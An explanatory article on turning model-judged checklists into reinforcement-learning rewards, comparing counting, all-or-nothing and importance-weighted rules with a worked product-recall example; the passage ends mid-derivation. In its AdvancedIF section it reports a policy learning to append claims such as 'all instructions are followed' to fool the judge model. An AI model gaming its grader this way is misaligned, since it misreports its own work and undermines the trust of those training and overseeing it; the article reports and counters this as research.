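# Checklist rewards for reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks: weighting violated requirements by importance and severity

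## How a checklist judged by a model becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it write responses, giving each response a number called the reward, and adjusting the model to make responses like the high-reward ones more likely. For tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice, a research report or a letter to customers, researchers increasingly get the reward from a checklist. A second language model decides whether the response meets each requirement on the checklist, and a formula combines these decisions into the reward. The checklist is usually called a rubric, a word that comes from schools. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that a school rubric is a guide to what graders should assess and what stronger and weaker work looks like.

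The formula that converts checklist judgments into a reward strongly affects what the model learns to write. A product recall notice can have a heading, a date, a contact number and clear refund instructions, but leave out the sentence telling customers to stop using the product. Some formulas still give that notice a high reward, and training then makes the model more likely to write similar notices.

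Checklist rewards grew out of safety training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) begins their history with Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that judged every response by one fixed list of written principles, followed by Rule Based Rewards (2024), which put written rules for safe behaviour directly into the reward. Rubrics specific to one request became common in testing before they became common in training. HealthBench, for example, contains 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then used request-specific rubrics as the reward itself. By 2026 the method had spread well beyond text, and Shan and Shao list versions for research agents, models that read images, and audio. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that turned raw documents into 100,000 training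 examples in ten domains, each with its own rubric. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, calls the subject one of the most popular in current AI research. It is hard to tell how many commercial models depend on the method, since companies seldom publish their training methods in enough detail.

### Why open-ended tasks lack an automatic check

In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can often compute the reward. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a typical rule in which the model receives +1 if its final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 otherwise. Answers containing roots and fractions are hard for a program to compare, so the team had a language model reword the problems so that every answer was a whole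 number.

A recall notice doesn't end in a number that can be checked against an answer key. Two excellent notices may not share a sentence, and a dangerous one may differ from an excellent one only by a missing line. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that open-ended problems have no definitive reference answer, so it is hard to produce an automatic signal for training.

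Before rubrics, researchers commonly got around this in two ways. One was to collect many human choices between pairs of responses and train a separate reward model to predict them. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial features like length and formatting. The other was to ask a language model for a single score, say from 1 to 10. This is easy to do, but the standard behind the score is hidden inside the model, and *The Rules of the Game* reports that the scores are often inconsistent.

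A written rubric lets people read, dispute and edit the grading standard, but it does not offer the certainty of a maths check. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for this kind of grading, describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. Anyone can see which items a response lost points on, but a language model still judges whether the response meets each item. Even so, Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking a maths answer amounts to using a rubric with a single criterion and a program as the judge.

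### Rubrics, criteria and judges

The policy is the language model being trained. A rubric is the checklist for one prompt. Each item on it is called a criterion, or requirement, and often has a weight. The judge is the language model that decides whether a response meets each criterion. The policy usually sees only the prompt, so the rubric affects it only through the rewards.

Rubrics tend to be short. Those in *Rubrics as Rewards* have 7 to 20 criteria, which a language model wrote with access to a reference answer. The paper also calls for each criterion to stand alone, so that a judge can assess it without consulting the others. In *Autorubric*, a set of 402 instruction-following prompts averages 7.44 criteria per prompt, all yes-or-no questions that human experts curated.

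Presence-based criteria require a response to include something, such as "names the affected batches", while absence-based criteria require it to leave something out, such as "does not blame the customer". Each criterion's type is fixed before any response is read. A blank page satisfies every absence-based criterion and no presence-based one, so the mixture determines whether a policy gains more by adding material or by cutting it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined RubricHub, a widely used training set. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) quotes its finding that 90.2% of RubricHub's criteria are presence-based and 8.6% are absence-based.

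A rubric can discourage an unwanted behaviour in two ways. It can give a positive weight to "The notice avoids blaming the customer", so that a "yes" from the judge adds points, or a negative weight to "The notice blames the customer", so that a "yes" subtracts points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the negative weight. The two are easy to confuse, and giving the second wording a positive weight would reward the policy for blaming the customer.

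### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, and the policy writes a group of different responses to it. Gunjal et al. and Ryu et al. both use groups of 16 and train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which grades each response against the others in its group.

The judge then considers one response at a time and gives a verdict on each criterion, normally 1 for met and 0 for not met. With 16 responses and 7 to 20 criteria, a single prompt needs 112 to 320 verdicts, which is one reason to use a small, cheap judge. Some systems allow a middle verdict. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research and write long answers, uses a judge that can give 0, 0.5 or 1.

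An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts into one reward. The most common rule is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets, also known as its coverage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats the choice of rule as separate from the choice of criteria, which is useful because the same checklist can produce very different rewards. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of scoring the same responses and found that each produced a differently shaped distribution of scores. Continuous scores tended to bunch together, checklists tended to give sparse signals, and deductions for flaws could be too harsh.

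GRPO does not use the reward directly. It first converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the response stands above or below its group. For a group of G responses with rewards R₁ to R_G, the formula, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write it, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from μ. Suppose four responses earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The average is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.158, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26.

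Rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 would give the same four advantages, as would 0.70, 0.69, 0.67 and 0.66, because subtracting the average removes the overall level and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. An aggregation rule therefore affects a GRPO update only through how it ranks the responses and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards. (Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division, so the absolute gaps matter too.) The best response in a bad group also gets a positive advantage, so if every notice in a group omits the stop-use warning, training still reinforces the ones with the better layout.

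The step ends with an update that makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response. Nothing in the update directly identifies which sentences earned or lost points, so a notice with a positive advantage has its faults reinforced along with its merits, and it takes many groups to separate them. GRPO also limits how far a single update pushes a token's probability, typically to a change of about 20 per cent.

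Training repeats this many times. *Autorubric* reports a small run on its 402 prompts, with a fifth held out for validation. On the held-out prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 of 81 to 30 of 81. Responses became a third shorter, so the gain did not come from padding. The improvement is modest and probably slightly overstated, since the team used the same held-out prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. On the training prompts, the score peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

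### When every response earns the same reward

If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so training code has to avoid dividing by zero, usually by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update, whether the responses were all excellent or all terrible.

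For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick calculate how often all G responses in a group receive the same reward. If the policy passes with probability p, the chance is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, that is under 1% for a prompt the policy passes half the time and 66% for one it passes 95% of the time. The average across 215,608 mathematics problems, using their actual pass rates, was 44%. They also prove that, when k of the G responses pass, the strength of the push from failing towards passing responses equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, this is 0.5 when four pass, about 0.33 when only one passes, and zero when all pass.

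A rubric with several criteria can produce many different rewards, so exact ties should be rarer than with pass-or-fail marks. Ties still occur whenever the aggregation rule gives the same score to many different failures. They also become more likely as training succeeds, because more responses meet every criterion. Li and colleagues observed a milder form of this, in which a fixed scorer's rewards fell within a narrower range as the policy improved.

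Near-ties cause a different problem. If 15 responses in a group of 16 earn the same reward and one earns slightly more, that response's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however small the difference. A single mistaken verdict on a trivial item could cause that difference, and the formula would treat the response much like a real success among 15 failures.

One remedy for exact ties is to discard the tied groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only groups whose responses have different rewards. In *DAPO*, adding this to the other techniques raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Resampling can add considerable computation, though. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to assess image quality, reports ties in 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%). Resampling removed them all and improved the results slightly, but it required 1.87 times as many responses and lengthened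 each pass through the data from 0.81 to 1.13 hours, and the team went back to plain GRPO.

### Importance and severity

A failure can matter because the requirement is important or because the violation is severe. Importance is how much a requirement matters to the task. The rubric's author sets it once for all responses, before any exist. Severity is how badly a particular response violates the requirement, so the judge can decide it only after reading that response.

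Violations of the same requirement can differ in severity, even though its importance stays the same. If a recall notice must name twelve affected batches, one notice might list eleven, another none, and a third the wrong numbers, so that owners of safe products throw them away and owners of dangerous ones keep using them. A requirement can also be completely violated but matter little, as when a notice has no greeting and nobody is harmed.

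A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record how severe a violation is. Weights can't supply that information because they are set in advance, and a half mark like the one in *DR Tulu* recovers only a little of it. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), each item has a fixed level of importance, the judge assigns a severity to each violation, and the two together determine the deduction. This gives the judge more to get wrong. Someone can find and correct an error about importance in the rubric, but the judge can make a new error about severity with every response.

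### A recall notice with eight requirements

Suppose a company asks a model to write a notice recalling a faulty product. The rubric has eight requirements, with weights that add up to 20. The policy writes four answers, A to D, and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Requirement | Importance | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell customers to stop using the product | Essential | 5 | missed | met | met | missed |
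| Name the affected batches | Essential | 5 | met | met | met | missed |
| Explain how to get a refund | Important | 3 | met | met | missed | met |
| Give a contact number | Important | 3 | met | met | met | met |
| Keep to the word limit | Optional | 1 | met | met | met | met |
| Include a heading | Optional | 1 | met | missed | missed | met |
| Include a greeting | Optional | 1 | met | missed | met | met |
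| Include the date | Optional | 1 | met | missed | met | met |

Answer A looks finished because it names the batches, explains the refund and has all the parts of a business letter, but it never tells customers to stop using the product. A customer could read the whole letter and keep using the product while waiting for the refund. Answer B is abrupt and has no heading, greeting or date, but it contains both pieces of safety information, the refund instructions and the telephone number.

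Answer C includes the warning and the batches but leaves out the heading and, more seriously, how to get a refund. The contact number partly makes up for the missing refund instructions, since customers can call and ask. Answer D is a courteous, correctly dated letter about refunds, but it mentions neither the danger nor the batches, so readers could not tell that they had a reason to act.

Most people responsible for a recall would send B, or C if they had to, and would refuse to send A or D. But A comes closest to completing the checklist, with only one omission.

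## Counting requirements: the instruction-following experiments

The simplest aggregation rule counts the requirements that a response meets and divides by the number on the list. Every requirement has the same weight, so nobody has to decide which ones matter most. Researchers still train with this reward. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), for example, uses it for prompts with several explicit constraints, each of which a program can check. If c₁ to cₙ are the verdicts, the reward is

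R = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

For the four recall notices, the formula gives these results:

| Answer | What it leaves out | Requirements met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop-use warning | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +1.41 |
| B | Heading, greeting, date | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | −1.41 |
| C | Refund instructions, heading | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| D | Stop-use warning, affected batches | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 |

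Training reinforces A, the notice with no safety warning, and suppresses B, the one most people would send. C and D score exactly the average, so they have no effect on the update. Every item on the rubric is reasonable, and the problem comes entirely from giving a greeting the same weight as a warning.

Much simpler requests can go wrong in the same way. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it gets the higher score. The paper proposes weighting criteria by importance instead.

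### How the wording of the list changes the score

A count depends on how many items the checklist writer makes from each requirement. Suppose the writer replaces "Include a heading" with five items about the heading's position, wording and type, and that A and D, which have headings, meet all five. On the new twelve-item list, A scores 11/12, D 10/12, C 6/12 and B 5/12, so the advantages are +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. Training now reinforces A and D, which omit the warning, and suppresses B and C, which include it.

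If the author instead splits the stop-use warning into five items, C scores 10/12, B 9/12, A 7/12 and D 6/12, so the two safe notices get the positive advantages. Neither the notices nor what the company wants from them has changed.

An author can avoid the extra weight by dividing the original points among the parts. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) does this with HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote and vetted. A criterion worth P points becomes N criteria worth P/N each, and the same judge grades the same responses before and after the split. The paper predicts that scores will still move. Where a criterion demands several things at once, splitting allows partial credit and should raise scores. For example, if a recall notice must name all twelve affected batches, one that names eleven would go from earning nothing to earning eleven twelfths of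 the points, even though it fails to warn people who own something from the twelfth. Where any one of several things is enough, a response that used to earn all P points for one of them now earns only P/N, so scores should fall. Both predictions reverse for criteria that subtract points.

Overlapping items have much the same effect as splitting but are harder to notice. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one response explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. A less informative response beats it because a single recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Overlap can also penalize one fault more than once. If the recall rubric also had an item for whether the notice "says what customers should do now", A might lose two points for the missing warning.

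*Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses repeated requirements in a method that randomly drops criteria during training to make any one of them harder for the policy to exploit. If a requirement appears in r criteria and the method drops each independently with probability f, it drops all the copies together with probability only fʳ, which is 2.7% for three copies and a 30% chance of dropping each. The paper therefore groups criteria with similar wording into blocks and drops or keeps each block as a whole. This prevents one copy from still rewarding the requirement after the others are dropped, but when the block is kept, its three copies still have three times the influence of a single criterion.

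Dividing by the length of the list causes another distortion, since the penalty for the same violation shrinks as the list grows. Omitting the stop-use warning lowers the score by 0.125 on a list of eight and by 0.05 on a list of twenty. Under GRPO the division alone changes nothing, because all the responses to a prompt share one list and the advantage formula removes the scale. Extra items do harm under GRPO only if the responses differ on them, which gives a bad notice more ways to make up for omitting the warning. The division matters under Dr. GRPO, where the absolute gaps between scores count, and whenever scores from lists of different lengths are compared or held to a common pass mark.

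Auditors face this problem too. In *Compliance as a Trust Metric*, Wu and Konstantinidis (2026) built a system that checks hospital activity logs against privacy rules and compared ways of scoring four invented scenarios. Their count-based score was 1 minus the share of log entries that broke a rule. A doctor who opened one record without authorisation on 25 consecutive days scored 0.75. Missing a legal 30-day deadline under the right to erasure, a breach of the most critical rule in the comparison, scored 0.98, almost the same as the 0.99 for a single isolated breach of a less critical rule.

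The system's own score accounts for how critical the rule is, how many records and types of data the violations affect, and how long they last. Even so, it gave the missed deadline 0.478 and the repeated access 0.420, which still makes the critical breach look milder. Wu and Konstantinidis point out that an organisation could change the settings to put the deadline first. Their example shows that including importance in a formula doesn't guarantee that it will outweigh the other factors. One underlying fault can also breach several of their rules, and they leave this overlap for future work.

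### Fixed budgets for categories

One fix is to set the weight of each part of the task before writing any criteria. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) does this in MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which an AI agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Its rubric has 129 criteria in 12 categories, with 36 for formatting and only three for accuracy, perhaps because layout breaks down easily into small checks. If every criterion applied and counted equally, formatting would make up 28% of the score and accuracy 2%. The benchmark instead fixes formatting at 9.5% and accuracy at 19%, however many criteria each contains.

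Within a category, the weight of criterion i is

wᵢ = W × bᵢdᵢ / (sum of bⱼdⱼ over the category's applicable criteria)

where W is the category's budget and b is a base weight of 12, 5, 2 or 1, depending on importance. The factor d is normally 1. It is 0.35 for nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping what was already in the workbook. The category for assumptions, for example, has a budget of 7% and seven criteria, whose discounted weights add up to 11.9. One of them, with a base weight of 5, requires a single labelled date to control the whole timeline, and it is worth 5/11.9 × 7%, or 2.94% of the total. If a criterion with a base weight of 1 doesn't apply to a task, the others absorb its share and the date criterion rises to 3.21%. The category is still worth 7%.

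Adding twenty formatting checks to this rubric would reduce the weight of each formatting check but leave the weight of accuracy unchanged. Splitting a check can still shift weight between items in the same category, and a fault that touches two categories loses points in both. Category budgets also allow points earned on some requirements to make up for failures on others. Poeltl and colleagues say that an agent could generally score around 50% by returning the original workbook unchanged. Their main measure is the pass rate, where a pass requires every final calculation to be correct and allows only a few other violations. They also report the score because many agents pass no tasks. One agent averaged a score of 90.1 at its highest reasoning setting, yet no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks.

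### The AdvancedIF experiment

Another response to the faults of counting is to give no credit for an incomplete answer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, tested this at Meta by training a model with three aggregation rules. The all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. The fractional reward is the share of criteria met. The hybrid reward is the average of the two.

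The policy was Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. A data company's workers wrote the training prompts, and a second copy of the model, trained on thousands of expert rubrics, generated a rubric for each prompt. A third copy served as the judge. The team first trained it to imitate human verdicts on about 5,000 prompts, then rewarded it for agreeing with experts on about 14,000 more. Its agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728, on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723.

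Early in the project, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. The team added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions like these and one against responses that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

The test was AdvancedIF itself, a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with prompts and rubrics written by human experts. The experts kept only prompts that a model had failed. In one part, a single message contains six or more instructions; *Autorubric* used these 402 prompts for its small training run. Another part tests whether a model still follows instructions from earlier in a conversation, and the last tests whether it follows a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The score is the percentage of responses that meet every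 criterion, as judged by o3-mini.

| Reward used in training | Single message | Earlier turns | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward beat the fractional reward by 4.5 points. The hybrid's rank is less certain. Its reported average of 55.7 matches its first column, but its three columns average 52.8, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong cell. If the columns are right, the hybrid did slightly worse than the fractional reward, but all-or-nothing ranks first either way.

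The results for individual parts of the benchmark are less consistent than the averages. The fractional reward beat all-or-nothing by eight points on instructions from earlier turns, but on single messages it left the model almost eleven points worse than before training. The paper doesn't explain this pattern, and it gives only one figure for each design and part, with no measure of variation between runs. The team also tested the all-or-nothing model on two other benchmarks. Its score rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, which uses long conversations, and barely changed on IFEval, where the original model already scored 89.9.

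He and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. An all-or-nothing reward pushes the model to satisfy the whole rubric, which is also what the benchmark measures. A fractional reward may also be noisier, because the judge can be wrong about any individual criterion.

The first reason is convincing, but it limits what we can learn from the experiment. AdvancedIF and the all-or-nothing reward both give zero to a response that meets seven of eight criteria, the same score as a response that meets none. The model therefore did best when its training reward matched the test. This is a good result for anyone who needs full compliance, but it gives little evidence of whether the responses that still fell short got better or worse.

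The second reason is doubtful. One wrong verdict on a list of eight requirements changes a fractional reward by 0.125, but it can change an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each item and its errors are independent, a perfect response to an eight-item rubric receives the all-or-nothing reward only 66% of the time. The all-or-nothing reward is steadier for poor responses, because the judge would have to make several errors at once to produce a false success.

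### Conflicting results on smaller models

Two other teams compared the same two rewards and got different results, despite using the same 16,000 training prompts and the same three small models, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, tested each model on seven benchmarks and counted only full compliance. The fractional reward scored higher in 17 of the 21 comparisons, with an average lead of about 0.7 points across all 21, so matching the training reward to the test evidently isn't always an advantage.

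In *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), the all-or-nothing reward beat the fractional reward in 15 of 21 comparisons across four benchmarks and several scoring methods. Part of its lead came from the Llama model, whose training with the fractional reward became unstable and left it below its starting score on IFEval. The paper also reports the share of AdvancedIF criteria that each model met, which He and colleagues did not. The two rewards never differed by more than 0.4 points on that measure. The two teams used different training software and judge versions, and either could be enough to reverse such small differences.

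*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why the better reward might depend on the model's starting abilities. In a simplified model of training, the push on a response equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common, mediocre response can therefore gain probability much faster than a rare, excellent one.

Suppose a prompt has an easy constraint and a hard one, and the policy meets both 1% of the time, only the easy one 50% of the time, and neither 49% of the time. With half a point for each constraint, the average reward is 0.26. The push towards each kind of response is its frequency times the amount its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for responses that meet both constraints and 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for those that meet only the easy one, about sixteen times as strong. With an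 all-or-nothing reward, the average is 0.01, so training pushes towards responses that meet both constraints and slightly away from those that meet only the easy one.

The team checked this by training a small Qwen3 model with GRPO on prompts that each had two constraints. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work. An appendix reports exceptions in which the model quickly learned both constraints with partial credit and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a gap in starting ability does not reliably predict on its own which reward will work.

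### When almost nothing earns a reward

An all-or-nothing reward, which researchers have also tried when training models to generate web applications, can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. All four recall notices miss at least one requirement, so they all score zero. The hybrid reward doesn't help here because, with no perfect response in the group, it is half the fractional reward. GRPO turns it into the same advantages as the fractional reward does, with A ranked highest.

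*Rubrics to Tokens* describes this as a choice between sparsity and ambiguity. The all-or-nothing reward multiplies the verdicts, so one failed requirement makes the whole reward zero. If a policy meets each of eight requirements 60% of the time, independently, only 1.7% of its responses meet all eight, and 76% of groups of sixteen responses contain none that do. A fractional reward can still distinguish between responses in those groups, but it can give the same score to responses that fail in quite different ways, as it does for C and D.

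The paper addresses this by identifying which words are responsible for each verdict. A separate model estimates how relevant each token is to each constraint, and training adds these estimates to the usual advantage at half weight. Across the benchmarks, full compliance was on average 2.5 points higher than with the ordinary rewards, and computing time rose by 8.5%. The method suits faults that appear in the text, such as a forbidden word. Omissions are harder because there may be no responsible token. In one example, a response should have begun "My Answer:" but began "Answer:", and the relevance scores dropped across the whole text. A missing safety warning would pose the same difficulty.

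When a response fails, Zhang and colleagues instead edit the prompt to remove the constraints it missed, then train on the new prompt and the same response as a success, alongside the original failure. This beat both ordinary rewards in all 21 of their comparisons. The method relies on the prompt stating its constraints explicitly, because a constraint such as "warn customers to stop using the product" can't be removed from a request that never mentioned it.

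Choosing prompts of suitable difficulty also helps. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a general-purpose model, uses the all-or-nothing reward with GRPO in groups of sixteen. The team dropped prompts that a stronger model couldn't satisfy in four attempts or that the policy already passed more than 80% of the time. They also kept the rubrics short, averaging 2.7 criteria per conversation. With three criteria and the same 60% success rate on each, only about 2% of groups would contain no success. The model's AdvancedIF score rose from 45.5 to 62.9 during this stage, but the team did not train with a fractional reward for comparison.

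The recipe also excludes optional requirements from the rubric. When the team included them, at about ten criteria per prompt, the policy began to write long, repetitive responses to try to cover everything. Its responses became shorter when the rubric contained only necessary requirements.

If the recall rubric kept only its four essential and important items, only notice B would earn a reward. Its advantage would be +1.73, and the other three would each get −0.58. The best notice would rank first, but C, which tells customers to stop using the product and names the batches, would get the same advantage as D, which does neither.

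## Weighting requirements by importance: Rubrics as Rewards

Importance weights allow partial credit without treating a greeting as the equal of a safety warning. Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights, this is the simple count again. The recall rubric's weights add up to 20, so the four notices score as follows:

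| Answer | What it leaves out | Weight lost | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop-use warning | 5 | 0.75 | +0.19 |
| B | Heading, greeting, date | 3 | 0.85 | +0.93 |
| C | Refund instructions, heading | 4 | 0.80 | +0.56 |
| D | Stop-use warning, affected batches | 10 | 0.50 | −1.67 |

The order is now sensible, with B first and both unsafe notices at the bottom. But D pulls the group's average down to 0.725, just below A's score, so A's advantage is still positive and training makes a notice without the safety warning slightly more likely. In a group of only A, B and C, A's advantage would be −1.22.

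Weighted checklists were used in training before they were applied in GRPO. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (2024) fitted the weights of its safety rules to sets of responses whose correct ranking was already known. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) used checklist scores to choose pairs of better and worse responses, then trained a model to prefer the better ones. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, instead used the checklist score directly as the reward.

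### From a reference answer to a weighted rubric

The Rubrics as Rewards team assembled 20,166 medical questions and 20,625 science questions, each with a reference answer. An OpenAI model, either o3-mini or GPT-4o, wrote a rubric for each question based on the question and its reference answer. Each rubric item has a short title, a category and one sentence stating exactly what to look for, so that a judge without medical training can check it. For a question about kidney stones, an Essential item might require the response to name a particular CT scan as the most sensitive test, and an Important item might require an explanation that the scan detects stones of different sizes.

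The category determines the weight:

| Category | What it covers | Weight | Average number per medical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | Critical facts and safety checks | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Important | Key reasoning, completeness, clarity | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Pitfall | Common mistakes to avoid | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The rubric-writing prompt also requires a number from 1 to 5, or −1 or −2 for a pitfall, but the weighted reward uses the category's fixed value instead.

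Gunjal and colleagues say that pitfall items are worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so meeting one adds points. But their prompt requires each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describes the mistake itself. Unless someone reworded such an item, its positive weight would give a response 0.8 points for making the mistake.

The prompt also defines an Essential item in medicine as one whose absence makes the response invalid. But an average medical rubric has a total weight of about 5.5, so under the formula, a response that misses one Essential item and meets everything else still scores 0.82.

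### Explicit and implicit aggregation

The paper calls the weighted formula explicit aggregation and compares it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the question, the response and the whole rubric at once, then returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The training code rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. The judge is instructed to consider all the items together and to give a lower rating to a response that violates several of them. The deduction for a missing safety warning is not fixed, so the judge decides it separately for each response.

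The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, for 300 steps on medicine or science, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested the medicine models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and the science models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For comparison, they also trained models with three simpler rewards. In the first, the judge rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the second, it rated them against the reference answer. The third used the same general criteria for every question, all with equal weights.

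| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.082 | 0.303 |
| Rating without a rubric | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| General rubric, equal weights | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| Explicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Explicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| Implicit, rubrics by o3-mini | 0.311 | 0.386 |
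| Implicit, rubrics by GPT-4o | 0.319 | 0.366 |

Implicit aggregation scored highest on both tests, whichever model wrote the rubrics. Its best scores were 28% higher on HealthBench and 13% higher on GPQA than those of ratings without a rubric. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report maximum gains of 31% and 7%, respectively. The GPQA results are less certain because accuracy varied across repeated tests of the same trained model, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to 0.05. Explicit aggregation with GPT-4o's rubrics did not change GPQA accuracy.

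In medicine, rubrics barely beat ratings against the reference answer, 0.319 to 0.316, so the reference answer itself was apparently almost as useful to a judge as a rubric based on it. The lead was larger in a second experiment, which used about 3,500 of HealthBench's own examples. Implicit aggregation reached 0.359, compared with 0.317 for ratings against the reference. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics without seeing a reference answer, the score fell to 0.320, so most of this lead depended on basing the rubrics on a good answer.

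### Why the single rating won

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria for each question better than fixed, hand-chosen weights do. In a summary of the method for a general audience on Scale AI's website, they recommend trusting a capable judge's understanding over a simple formula.

The experiment is weaker evidence against weights than this suggests, because switching to a single rating changed several things at once. Explicit aggregation uses yes-or-no verdicts, which ignore severity, whereas a judge giving one rating could consider severity as well as faults that no item covered. The paper also says that the team did not try other weighting schemes, so it is unknown how the explicit reward would have done with equal weights or with much heavier ones for Essential items.

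A further set of runs, all with implicit aggregation, varied the rubric given to the judge. The full rubric gave a HealthBench score of 0.372. Removing the importance weights gave 0.376, removing the pitfalls gave 0.384, and keeping only the Essential items gave 0.356. A general rubric gave 0.290. Question-specific criteria clearly helped, but including their importance weights made no visible difference.

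When a judge returns only one number for a list of requirements, it is hard to tell whether it weighed the items by importance or simply counted the violations. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found that some models resort to counting even when their instructions forbid it. They gave six open-weight models the exact results of comparing two responses on five criteria. A model could name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise, it had to report that the rubric didn't decide between them.

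In 1,345 pairs, each response was better on at least one criterion, so the rule allowed no winner. The models named one anyway in 9% to 81% of these pairs. The team swapped the order of the responses to remove choices that depended only on position. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same response both times, it picked the one that was better on more criteria. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments, so a stronger judge can avoid this error when it has an explicit rule.

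These tests used pairs rather than ratings from 1 to 10, but they show how implicit aggregation could go wrong. A judge that counts would give notice A the highest rating, and a reader couldn't tell why from the rating alone, as they could from a list of verdicts.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) raises a different objection, based on an informal argument about judges that compare two responses. When such a judge considers K criteria together, a difference on one competes with differences on all the others. With equal weights, this weakens the signal about each criterion by a factor of roughly K², or 64 for eight criteria. The paper therefore favours judging one criterion at a time. Separate verdicts help the judge notice each fault, but the formula still merges them into one number for GRPO.

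### When a weighted sum puts every essential failure last

A rubric's author may want any response that meets all the essential requirements to outrank any response that fails one. A weighted sum guarantees this only under a simple condition.

Let T be the total weight and N the combined weight of all the non-essential requirements. The worst response that still meets every essential requirement misses everything else, so it earns T − N. The best response that fails an essential requirement of weight e meets everything else, so it earns T − e. The first response ranks higher only if T − N > T − e, which simplifies to

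e > N

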